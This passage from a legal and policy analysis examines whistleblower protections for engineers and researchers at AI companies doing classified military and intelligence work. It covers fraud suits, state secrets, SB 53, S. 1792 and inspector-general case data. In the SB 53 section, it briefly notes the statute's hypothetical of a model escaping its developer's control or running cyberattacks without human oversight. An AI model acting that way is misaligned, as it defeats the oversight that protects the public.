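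A narrower reform would let a court award money but not restore access. The agency would still decide who sees its secrets, and its need for that control is the strongest argument for deference. The court would still have to decide why the agency acted, and El-Ganayni's case shows how quickly that question leads back to the merits of the clearance decision. Congress could direct judges to less difficult evidence, such as who knew about the complaint, when the investigation began, and how the agency treated others who broke the same rule. Judges would sometimes wrongly rule for an employee, but the agency would then owe damages without having to restore access to someone who might leak secrets.

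Such a law would depend on the phrase "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". If the D.C. Circuit accepts the government's argument that the Constitution puts these decisions beyond any court, the president's lawyers would say that Congress cannot provide otherwise. To avoid that dispute, Congress or the president could make a more modest change and let the judges who already hear contractors' cases resolve an open security report for an employee without a sponsor. The engineer could then look for another job, though she would not get her old one back.

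## Can fraud law or AI whistleblower laws fill the gaps?

An engineer who works under an "other transaction" agreement, or for Army intelligence, may fall outside both section 4701 and section 3234. If her company lied to get the government's money, the False Claims Act could still protect her. Its ban on reprisals covers "any employee, contractor, or agent" and has no exclusion for intelligence work. The act defines a claim as a demand for money "whether under a contract or otherwise", so it should cover the Pentagon's AI deals despite their unusual legal form. But the act concerns fraud, so it may not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous model if her company didn't lie about it.

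### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army. A company violates it by knowingly submitting a false claim for payment or using a false record to get a claim paid. A court can order the company to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The engineer's lawyer would file the complaint under seal, so neither the company nor the public would know about it, and give the Justice Department a copy with her evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it. During that time the department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it does and the case succeeds, she normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If she continues alone and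 wins, she receives 25 to 30 percent. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such private suits violate the Constitution, though other courts had upheld them.

Filing under seal does not authorize a court clerk, or the whistleblower's own lawyer, to see classified information. She would have to arrange with the Justice Department to hand over the classified evidence securely, and her lawyer might have to write the complaint without it. That is difficult because judges require a fraud complaint to explain who lied, when and about what. She also can't easily proceed without a lawyer, since most federal appeals courts do not let people bring these suits on their own.

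The engineer can use the ban on reprisals, section 3730(h) of title 31, even if she never files a fraud suit. It protects lawful steps toward such a suit and "other efforts to stop" a violation, which can include a complaint to her manager. She has three years to sue in federal court and does not have to file with an inspector general first. If she wins, she is entitled to her job back, double her lost pay with interest, other compensation and her legal costs.

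She must usually show that she reasonably suspected fraud and that the company knew she was concerned about it. An email that says "the summaries drop too many warnings" may not be enough, and one that says "We told the customer that we had fixed this, and we haven't" would be much better. An arbitration agreement could keep her claim from a jury. If the government has revoked her clearance, the court may also refuse to examine why she lost her job, as the Fifth Circuit did when Dana Johnson sued Raytheon under this act.

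### When is a bad model a fraud?

Suppose the Defense Department agrees to pay the company $5 million once the model keeps at least 95% of the warnings in a set of test reports. In the company's own test, the model keeps 67%. If a manager reports 96% and sends the invoice, the engineer has evidence of a false claim. If he reports 67% and the department pays anyway, she probably has none.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood must be material, meaning important to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about a problem and still paid in full, the payment is strong evidence that the problem was not material. The officer in charge, who knows about the missing words and likes the tool, could therefore be a useful witness for the company. His knowledge would matter less if the officials who approved the payments had seen only the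 false test result. Prototype agreements add another difficulty, because the government expects some experiments to fail and may pay for the attempt.

Rhombus Power, a Palo Alto company, sells military AI that it says can forecast attacks. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the platform had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defense minister that it had been accurate to within 12 hours. The company has worked on classified programs and won a contract worth up to $200 million. In October 2026, POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* reported that Rhombus had often failed to deliver what it advertised. The investigation drew on former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments. Staff from at least one command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders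 to cover up product failures.

A former vice president of Rhombus sued the company in the summer of 2026, alleging that it failed to report foreign contacts and mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of intelligence products it sold overseas. A company spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated the allegations and found no evidence to corroborate them. No court is known to have ruled on them.

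A lawyer preparing a False Claims Act case would look for a false statement that led an American official to buy or pay for the product. Even if Roy's statements about Ukraine were wrong, a boast to a foreign minister or a television audience is not a claim for payment. The lawyer would also need the system's original forecasts, including those that did not come true, because a system that gives many warnings will sometimes be right by chance. On a classified program, those forecasts may be secret. The military assessments could help either side, since they suggest that the product fell short and that some customers knew it.

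Employees have made similar accusations against other contractors. In January 2026, former engineers at webAI told a North Carolina court that the company had allowed a "fake demo" and inaccurate presentations, putting a Defense Department deal at risk (Harrison 2026, *Ex-WebAI Engineers Say Demos Were 'Faked' In Major Deals*). That April, two executives sued a defense contractor, alleging that it had fired them for reporting a $1.9 million fraud on a classified contract (Koo 2026, *Defense Contractor Fired Execs For Flagging Fraud, Suit Says*). These are only allegations, but the second case suggests that employees can at least begin such a suit in public when the contract is classified.

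### The missile-defense engineer

Nira Schwartz's dispute with the defense company TRW is an early example of an engineer accusing a contractor of misrepresenting software that had to interpret uncertain data. TRW hired her in September 1995. The company was developing software to tell enemy warheads from decoys using readings from a sensor in space. In February 1996 she reported that, in her tests, a planned addition to the software could not pick out the key features of various targets. She demanded that TRW inform the Defense Department and Rockwell, the company above it on the contract. TRW fired her in March.

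Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act in April, alleging that TRW had hidden or falsely reported the addition's performance. She later made similar allegations about the basic software and a June 1997 flight test. TRW denied manipulating the test data.

The Pentagon's criminal investigators spent more than two years on the case, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002). Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon oversee the program, tested the software on simulated targets and found that it nearly always met the requirements. But Nichols had given the software perfect knowledge of what the targets would look like. One investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office asked a panel of scientists from federally funded research centers for another review. The panel analyzed flight-test data that TRW and Boeing had selected and processed, and got essentially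 the same results as TRW. Boeing had by then bought Rockwell's part of the project. The Justice Department relied mainly on these reviews when it declined to join the suit in March 1999, and Schwartz continued it alone.

GAO concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight test. It also found that by April 1998 the contractors had disclosed the main problems in writing, including that the software's success in picking out the mock warhead rested on about a third of the signals the sensor had collected. Their first report, in August 1997, had called the sensor's performance "excellent". The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* says the first detailed written disclosures came that December, after Schwartz had added fraud allegations to her suit. Officials said the companies had told them about the problems in August, but nobody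 could produce a record.

An AI company could cause the same kind of dispute by testing its model on only the third of the field reports where the model did best. Whether that was fraud would depend on what the company told the government about the two-thirds it left out.

### How secrecy can end a fraud suit

By February 2003 the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss Schwartz's case under the state secrets privilege. Representative Howard Berman and Senator Chuck Grassley, two sponsors of the act's 1986 amendments, objected. Berman argued that the court could hear at least some of her allegations without secret documents, because the Government Accountability Office had discussed them in an unclassified report. His office's press release, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), also said the report had verified many of her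 allegations, but the report did not go that far.

No published ruling on that request is known, so it is unclear how the TRW case ended. Schwartz also sued Raytheon, alleging that it had falsely claimed to have met the terms of a defense contract. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit on state-secrets grounds, because the government had decided that the suit threatened military secrets and Schwartz had not shown that the parties could argue it without them. The two-paragraph ruling does not discuss whether her accusations were true.

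To claim the state secrets privilege, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal request. If the judge accepts it, the judge excludes the secret evidence and the case continues without it. The judge must dismiss the case if the employee can't prove their claim without the secret evidence, if the company needs that evidence for a valid defense, or if the subject of the suit is itself a secret.

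The engineer's case could fail because of the company's defense, even if she needed no secrets to prove her own claims. Her tests on public documents might show that the model loses a third of its warnings. The company might reply that it told the government about a different test, on classified field reports, which the model passed. She would lose if the judge agreed that this could be a valid defense and that nobody could safely present it.

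Press reports would not help her much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege*, the Supreme Court held in 2022 that information that appears to be public can remain privileged as long as the government has not officially confirmed or denied it. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Court left the parties where they had stood on the day they sued. The same result in a fraud case would let an AI company keep money it had already received.

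Even without claiming the privilege, the Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a private fraud suit over the employee's objection. In 2023 the Supreme Court said that judges should nearly always grant such requests if the department gives a reasonable argument. An agency embarrassed by a failed AI program could therefore urge the department to end the case, although the department has a financial reason to let a strong case continue.

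A claim under section 3730(h) has a better chance of surviving. The engineer would need to show that she reasonably suspected fraud and that the company punished her for it, but not that the fraud happened. Much of her evidence would be ordinary emails and performance reviews.

Secrecy does not always protect contractors from fraud suits. In 2009 Northrop Grumman, which had bought TRW, agreed to pay $325 million to settle a qui tam suit about faulty satellite parts. TRW had billed the parts to the National Reconnaissance Office, an intelligence agency, according to Berger Montague's *Whistleblower Exposes Massive Defense Fraud in Faulty Military Satellite Parts Case* (2013). A government investigation had concluded that the companies had not tested the parts properly. When a program is secret, an employee's chances of winning such a suit depend heavily on whether the government supports her,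 because it controls most of the evidence.

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has banned companies that train the largest AI models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who tests models at headquarters is probably covered. The accountant is not, and the engineer might not be if her job is to make the model work for analysts.

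The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

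SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If a summary that omitted warnings led officers to bomb the wrong building, the number of victims might be below the law's threshold, and the government would argue that the strike was lawful. SB 53 is much more useful to a researcher who finds that a commercial model gives expert help with a biological weapon, whether or not the researcher's company has a federal contract.

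Under SB 53, the employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general's staff generally cannot receive classified information. Some state officials hold clearances, mostly for work on terrorism and emergencies, but they must also have the agency's permission and a need to know. California can't change this because the federal government controls access to its classified information.

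According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, however, a 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher could therefore show the attorney general confidential test results that proved his company had broken SB 53, but not if those results came from a classified test for the NSA.

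A cleared safety researcher should take classified evidence of a catastrophic risk to a federal inspector general, who probably counts as a "federal authority" under California's SB 53. She could then claim the law's protection without showing the evidence to anyone in state government. If she later sued, the federal government could still claim the state secrets privilege.

### Other state laws

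LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies. It protects employees in any job who report to a government agency or within the company that a federal, state or local law has been violated. The engineer could use it if officials or her company had broken a law, but not if the model was merely dangerous.

New York's general whistleblower law also covers "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not be catastrophic, and employees can report it to Congress or a federal agency. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, which is awkward if their manager has no clearance. The engineer could meet this requirement by showing her manager the fault in public documents. This law is more useful to her than New York's RAISE Act, which regulates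 how developers of the most advanced models manage safety. Illinois protects reports of similar dangers.

State laws might not apply on a military base. Many bases are federal enclaves, where state laws passed after the federal government took control of the land generally have no effect unless Congress allows them. For this reason, a California appeals court in *Taylor v. Lockheed Martin* (2000) rejected state-law retaliation claims by an employee who had worked at Vandenberg Air Force Base. An engineer on a base could therefore have weaker state rights than a colleague doing the same work at the company's headquarters.

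### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any private employer. It does not require a federal contract and has no exclusion for intelligence work, so it would reach employees whom the contractor laws can miss.

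Under the bill, an employee could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider the coverage of dangers the bill's most important feature, because an AI company can create a serious danger without clearly breaking a law. The reference to national security would help the engineer, who could argue that the missing words mislead military analysts and would not first have to prove gross mismanagement. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model.

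Supporters have criticized the requirement that someone failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it would make the employee prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response as a defense. In the engineer's case, the company might say that it told the officer in charge about the missing words and he accepted the risk. She might know that the officials above him never heard about it, but be unable to prove it without classified information.

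Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill would not protect outside evaluators from retaliation by the AI company whose model they test. An evaluator who finds a fault in a model before it reaches a classified network could lose access to the company's models and have no claim against the company under the bill.

Under the bill, employees could report to the attorney general, the "appropriate regulatory official", regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to address the problem. The bill does not name inspectors general. The Defense Department's inspector general has a criminal investigative service, so an employee could argue that the office is a law enforcement agency. That argument is weaker for the NSA's inspector general.

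S. 1792 never mentions classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who showed a classified report to an uncleared supervisor, or to a member of Congress with no authority to see it, would probably lose the bill's protection. The bill creates no secure way to report to Congress and does not specify which recipients may receive classified information. Bullock and Arnold approve of limiting the recipients to suitable officials and people inside the company, because this protects trade secrets. But the list suits classified evidence poorly, because it includes legislators who have no authority to see such evidence and omits inspectors general.

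An employee who faced reprisal would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She could win reinstatement, compensation and double back pay, and no arbitration agreement could take these rights away. The bill borrows the Labor Department procedures from an aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees 90 days to complain. The safest assumption is that the same deadline would apply, even though the bill allows years to bring the later lawsuit.

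The bill does not specify how the Labor Department should handle classified evidence, and the department's investigators may not be cleared for the program. The bill also does not limit the state secrets privilege or the Egan rule. LawAI has suggested that a federal law create an office to receive reports about AI, run by an agency used to handling sensitive information. If Congress gave that office cleared staff and secure rooms, and added inspectors general to the bill's list, the engineer would at least know where to report.

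### Will Congress act?

No vote on S. 1792 is known as of early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). This gave the proposal a better chance, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but no vote to adopt the amendment has been reported. S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

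The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had not published its text.

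A law like that could override SB 53's ban on reprisals, depending on its wording. It would be less likely to affect section 1102.5 or New York's whistleblower law, which apply to employers in general. If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing something like S. 1792, the researcher who found a model helping with biological weapons could lose his clearest protection in California, unless his company had a federal contract or had broken another law.

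## How have these channels worked in practice?

If the company fires the engineer for reporting the missing words, she can ask for an investigation, but published figures suggest that few people in her position get one that ends in their favor. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017), the Defense Department's inspector general closed 110 reprisal cases involving contractors' employees in fiscal year 2015. The office dismissed 95 and fully investigated six, and the employees withdrew the other nine. No breakdown of contractor cases for a later year is known to be public.

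### Complaints from defense contractors' employees

The inspector general closed 78 of the 95 dismissed cases as needing no action and declined to act on the other 17. GAO checked a sample of files for missing documents but did not question the office's judgment, so nobody outside the office has said how many of those employees deserved an investigation.

The six investigations were also slow. In fiscal 2015, the average contractor investigation took 285 days, against a legal limit of 180 days. Over three years, more than 83% of the investigations for civilian and contractor employees missed their deadline or the office's own target. Whistleblower Network News reported that a later GAO review found military and contractor investigations took an average of 541 days in 2018, up from 394 the year before. That average includes service members' cases, so it may overstate how long a contractor's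 employee waits.

An engineer with a claim under section 4701 can sue after 210 days instead of waiting that long, but she may have to do so without the inspector general's findings. According to HRD, the judge in Floret Ikome's EPA case held that the equivalent civilian law does not require an inspector general to finish an overdue report, because the employee can go straight to court. Ikome had already filed an earlier lawsuit but had not raised his whistleblower claims in it.

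The inspector general's recent public reports contain less detail about contractors than GAO's. From April through September 2025, the office closed nine reprisal investigations and found that reprisal had occurred in one, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The nine could include cases involving civilians and service members as well as contractors' employees. In its account of this work, the office did not give the number of contractor employees who had complained or how long their cases took. For the next six months, the summary of DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), from the same office under the department's newer name, gives a combined total of 15 investigations into reprisal, misconduct by senior officials, and other matters. Congress may have more information, because after GAO's 2017 review the office began sending several committees letters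 twice a year on how long contractor cases take.

Some employees settle before an investigation ends. In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General closed 12 military and contractor reprisal investigations and resolved 29 reprisal complaints through mediation or similar methods, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. An employee who settles may get money or a good reference without any finding against the company, so the number of substantiated cases understates how many employees benefited from filing a complaint. The article did not give the terms of the settlements or the number that involved contractors.

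The early figures for civilian agencies were worse. In the first two and a half years of the civilian contractor law, employees filed 127 reprisal complaints, and inspectors general investigated 44. By mid-2016 they had finished 27 of those investigations and substantiated none of the complaints, according to POGO's *Govt Watchdog Finds Flaws in Implementation of Contractor Whistleblower Law*, which cites another GAO review. The sample is small, and 17 investigations were still open.

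### A guard, a logistics worker and a factory

In the middle of 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general substantiated only one reprisal, against a security guard at a Honeywell site in Minneapolis. The guard worked for a subcontractor on a defense contract and had reported falsified time records, neglected security duties, illegal drug activity, and political and racist comments. Investigators found that Honeywell had retaliated by telling the subcontractor to remove the guard. In August 2025, the Air Force said the official responsible for acting on the report was still reviewing it.

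An earlier case against L.C. Industries, in Vicksburg, Mississippi, had gone on longer. The report has a fiscal 2024 number, so the inspector general issued it by September 30, 2024. In August 2025, long after the 30-day limit for a decision, the Army said its response was "pending litigation".

In March 2026 the office substantiated a complaint from an employee of the contractor Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services in Crane, Indiana. The employee had given information to a Navy investigation of a civilian official, who then directed the company to remove the employee from the contract. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC Crane, Indiana* (2026) found that both the official and the company had retaliated. This is encouraging for the engineer, whose customer might also ask the company to replace her, because it suggests that a company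 can't always excuse a removal by saying an official wanted it.

Investigators believed all three employees, but none of the published updates mentions an order to rehire or pay them. There is no known published case of the Defense Department granting such relief to an employee of an AI company or to anyone who complained about classified work for a contractor. Orders and settlements are not always public, so unpublished cases may exist. The guard's evidence probably included time sheets and witnesses that an investigator could examine without special access. The engineer's best evidence is in classified field reports, so her case would take longer to investigate even if it were just as strong.

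### Complaints from intelligence workers

GAO also published the fullest count of complaints in the intelligence agencies, in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). Six inspectors general, including the ICIG and those of the CIA and the NSA, received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints. Completed cases took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The 87 cases still open in August 2019 had lasted 589 days on average.

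GAO also read a selection of reprisal files. Three of the six offices, including the one at the National Reconnaissance Office, had not consistently recorded whether they had told complainants about their rights and the progress of their cases. That information matters because employees have a limited time to appeal. The offices accepted all 23 of GAO's recommendations and have since carried out most of them. One that GAO still listed as open was for the ICIG to set target times for its investigations.

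In an earlier inspection, ICIG staff examined 190 alleged cases of reprisal at six agencies and found that the agencies had decided in favor of the whistleblower in one, which took 742 days. The office stopped the inspection in April 2017, when it was nearly finished, according to *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, a news article reposted on Seenthis. Because the office never published the results, outsiders can't check how the inspectors chose the cases or whether the agencies decided them correctly. But later figures from the Defense Intelligence Agency also show few successful claims. Of eight reprisal investigations that its inspector general reported on between April and September 2020, one substantiated the claim, according to DIA OIG.

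The Intelligence Community Inspector General's most recent *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six completed reprisal investigations for October 2025 through March 2026. The office partly substantiated one complaint, brought by a government employee, and rejected the other five.

One of the five claims it rejected is the closest match to the engineer's situation. A contractor working for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence alleged that two government employees had retaliated for protected disclosures by cutting off the contractor's access to computer systems and recommending that the main contractor end the contract. The public summary gives no reasons for the finding, so readers can't tell whether the claim was weak or just hard to prove. Judging by the case number, the office appears to have opened the file in 2023. If so, the contractor waited at least two years for an answer.

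### Urgent concerns and review panels

In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee in June that the ICIG had received 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years. About 120,000 employees, contractors and service members work in the intelligence agencies and the programs under the Director of National Intelligence, so very few of them use this route in any year.

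None of the seven complaints that the office counted between October 2025 and March 2026 had reached Congress by the end of that period. Fox found that three were not urgent concerns. Two complainants were not eligible to file, one withdrew, and one case was still open. His office's procedure is not to forward complaints that don't meet the definition of an urgent concern, so he did not send the three he rejected to the Director of National Intelligence. The wording of the statute seems to require him to forward more complaints than he does. Under this procedure, his reading of the definition is enough to keep a complaint from the Director.

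His reasons suggest what an engineer's complaint would need. He objected that one complainant had guessed at officials' motives without direct knowledge of them. Another complaint concerned an agency's handling of a discrimination case, which he considered a personal employment matter rather than an intelligence activity. A count of the missing warnings would meet the first objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The engineer would do better to leave any quarrel with her manager out of the complaint and report it separately as a reprisal.

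Eligibility could be a bigger obstacle. One of the two ineligible complainants alleged that a defense contractor had used top-secret information to make reports that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The allegation concerned intelligence, but the complainant's employer did not work for an intelligence agency, so the office passed the matter to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies and had no duty to tell Congress. The same could happen to an engineer whose company has only an ordinary defense agreement, even if her complaint concerned secret intelligence reports.

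Few employees have reached an External Review Panel. In the six months to March 2026, the ICIG received five new requests for panels and closed three. One panel was open but still awaiting its members, and 28 requests were still under evaluation. At three closures every six months, the office would need more than four years to clear those 28. Either many of the requests still lack the complete record that starts the 90-day deadline, or the office is missing that deadline.

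A former intelligence employee complained that one such request had been refused. The ICIG ruled that the person could not use the urgent-concern route for this complaint, but his office reviewed its procedures and moved the panel program from its investigators to its lawyers in February 2026. The ICIG expects the change to speed up decisions.

A panel's finding in a whistleblower's favor may not be final. In 2016 a panel found that George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against a member of his own staff. The Defense Department later rejected the finding.

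### Why do so few complaints succeed?

Inspectors general would say many claims are weak. Filing is free, and an employee who lost her job may believe her complaint was the reason when the company had already planned to cut her position. Some complaints reach the wrong office or repeat a case that another agency is handling. These explanations probably account for many dismissals, but no one can test them without access to the files.

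In a 2017 GAO review, about 29% of the staff interviewed at the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General said they had seen colleagues or managers do things that seemed biased, according to Constantine Cannon's *GAO Critiques DOD OIG Process for Investigating Whistleblower Retaliation*. GAO interviewed all 24 investigators who handled civilian and contractor reprisal cases, as well as their supervisors. It did not establish that bias had changed the result of any case. The office has since required investigators who step aside from a case to explain the conflict of interest in writing.

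Other complaints fail because of gaps in the law, even when the company plainly punished the employee for speaking up. Published totals seldom separate these complaints from ones where investigators found no reprisal.

The totals also leave out people who never complain. GAO's March 2026 report on whistleblower programs at the tax and securities agencies found that employees were reluctant to come forward, according to Outten & Golden's *New GAO Report Addresses Whistleblower Protections & Incentives* (2026). Those agencies can pay large rewards for information. An engineer has even more reason to stay quiet if she would get no reward and could lose her clearance.

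She may also worry that the investigators will not keep her name private. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files* (2019) reported that between 2016 and 2018, staff in the Defense Department inspector general's office could open many restricted whistleblower files they had no need to see.

These published figures don't separate complaints about AI from other complaints. The ICIG has examined how the Director of National Intelligence's office uses AI, and credits its discussions with Congress for several AI provisions in the intelligence act for 2026. That work concerned the government's own use of AI, not reports from employees of AI companies. An absence of published complaints from these employees is weak evidence that they have none, because most of the companies' classified work is less than two years old and an investigation can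 take longer than that.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office handles complaints under section 4701. The emails cited "changing priorities", and Trump said such removals were common.

Trump's removal of inspectors general had some precedent. Ronald Reagan removed the ones he inherited in 1981, although he later rehired several. But since 2022 the law has required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Critics, including some Republicans, objected to the lack of notice. Many also argued that an inspector general who can be fired without warning will be slower to investigate the president's appointees.

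Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The government argued that the Constitution lets the president remove them whenever he likes. In September 2025, federal district judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give Congress the required 30 days' notice and then dismiss them again. The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to object but does little to keep an inspector general in office.

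Steven Stebbins, the Defense Department's acting inspector general after Storch, said in his report on the six months to September 2025 that the department had not tried to interfere with his office's independence. Platte Moring had taken over as inspector general by May 2026. The published reprisal figures from before and after the dismissals are too small, and combine too many kinds of case, to show whether contractors' employees are now doing better or worse.

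There is more evidence about the offices' general capacity. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that federal inspectors general were doing less oversight as their staffs shrank. Their reports have also taken longer, though a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 probably explains part of the delay.

The Energy Department's inspector general opened 45 whistleblower-retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, up from five the year before, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. The rise could mean that managers are retaliating more, employees are more willing to report it, or the office is more willing to investigate. An AI company employee who works on an Energy Department contract and files a retaliation complaint might have to wait behind those cases.

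### The ICIG's office under Christopher Fox

Tamara Johnson was the acting ICIG when she considered the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. Fox, who had been an adviser to Gabbard a few months earlier, succeeded Johnson in the autumn of 2025. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, objected to Fox's appointment. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt also criticized Gabbard for placing another adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office on May 9, 2025, two weeks after the whistleblower reportedly first called its hotline.

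Greenblatt's concern is reasonable, because an employee with a complaint about the director would hesitate to take it to an office where the director's advisers work. But his statement does not show that Kirk influenced Johnson's finding. Fox says his office is free of outside interference, and the Senate confirmed him under a law that requires inspectors general to be chosen without regard to politics.

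Under Fox, the office opened 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, up from 169 in the same months a year earlier. Of these, 101 came from members of the public, 111 from the Director of National Intelligence's own office and 17 from the NSA, so the increase is poor evidence that people across the intelligence agencies trust him more.

Fox has been harsher about the system than many of its critics. He told the House committee that a "passive culture" among inspectors general had left gaps in oversight for decades, and that intelligence agencies often delayed or obstructed his investigators. In January 2026 he received an urgent-concern complaint about an agency that had investigated some of the director's staff. He asked that agency's inspector general for related records. The office replied that it knew of none, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier.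 At the 14-day deadline, Fox wasn't confident that he had the evidence he needed to decide.

This example shows that Fox will criticize other agencies, but he was investigating on behalf of people who worked for the director. It isn't evidence that he would be as forceful in a case against the director.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General has asked Congress for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, which the proposed Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act would provide. He cited a contractor who searched 159 people's security profiles without permission in 2021. His office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who kept working in the intelligence community for another 15 months.

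Fox's request for better access to records may matter more to the engineer. The law entitles the ICIG to see any information he needs, however secret, but his staff cannot open most records held outside the director's office. They have to ask the agency for them, and sometimes the request goes to the people under investigation. If the engineer reported the missing words at the NSA, Fox might have 14 days to get the model's test results from the managers who had chosen to ignore them.

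## Which concerns about military and intelligence AI would be protected?

Employees of AI companies who object to military work have mostly done so publicly, by signing letters or resigning. Whistleblower laws protect little of this, because the employees were opposing a deal and had no specific wrongdoing to report. Only one employee of a leading AI company is publicly known to have taken a concern about military use to a US agency, and that concern involved Israel's armed forces.

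### Protests, resignations and a formal complaint

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone footage and help the military choose targets. Employees signed an open letter against the work, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and became wary of defense projects (Fortune, 2026).

In a new appeal on April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems make mistakes and can centralize power, as Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported. They also argued that Google could not monitor its models on classified networks cut off from the internet,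 according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Four days later, the Pentagon named Google among the companies whose AI it would put on those networks.

Section 3234 lists the head of an employee's company among the people who can receive a protected disclosure, so Pichai could have received one. But the letter opposed an agreement still under negotiation and described possible misuse in general terms, so its signers would have struggled to show that they had reported a violation or a specific danger. Federal labor law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but it is doubtful that this protection extends to objections about a company's choice of customers.

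Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. She wrote on social media that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation (Oreskovic, 2026). She also complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. She was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering, according to a correction in The Decoder (2026), so her resignation is poor evidence of what the people building the models had seen. In her posts, she criticized how OpenAI had decided on the deal but did not allege that anyone had broken a law.

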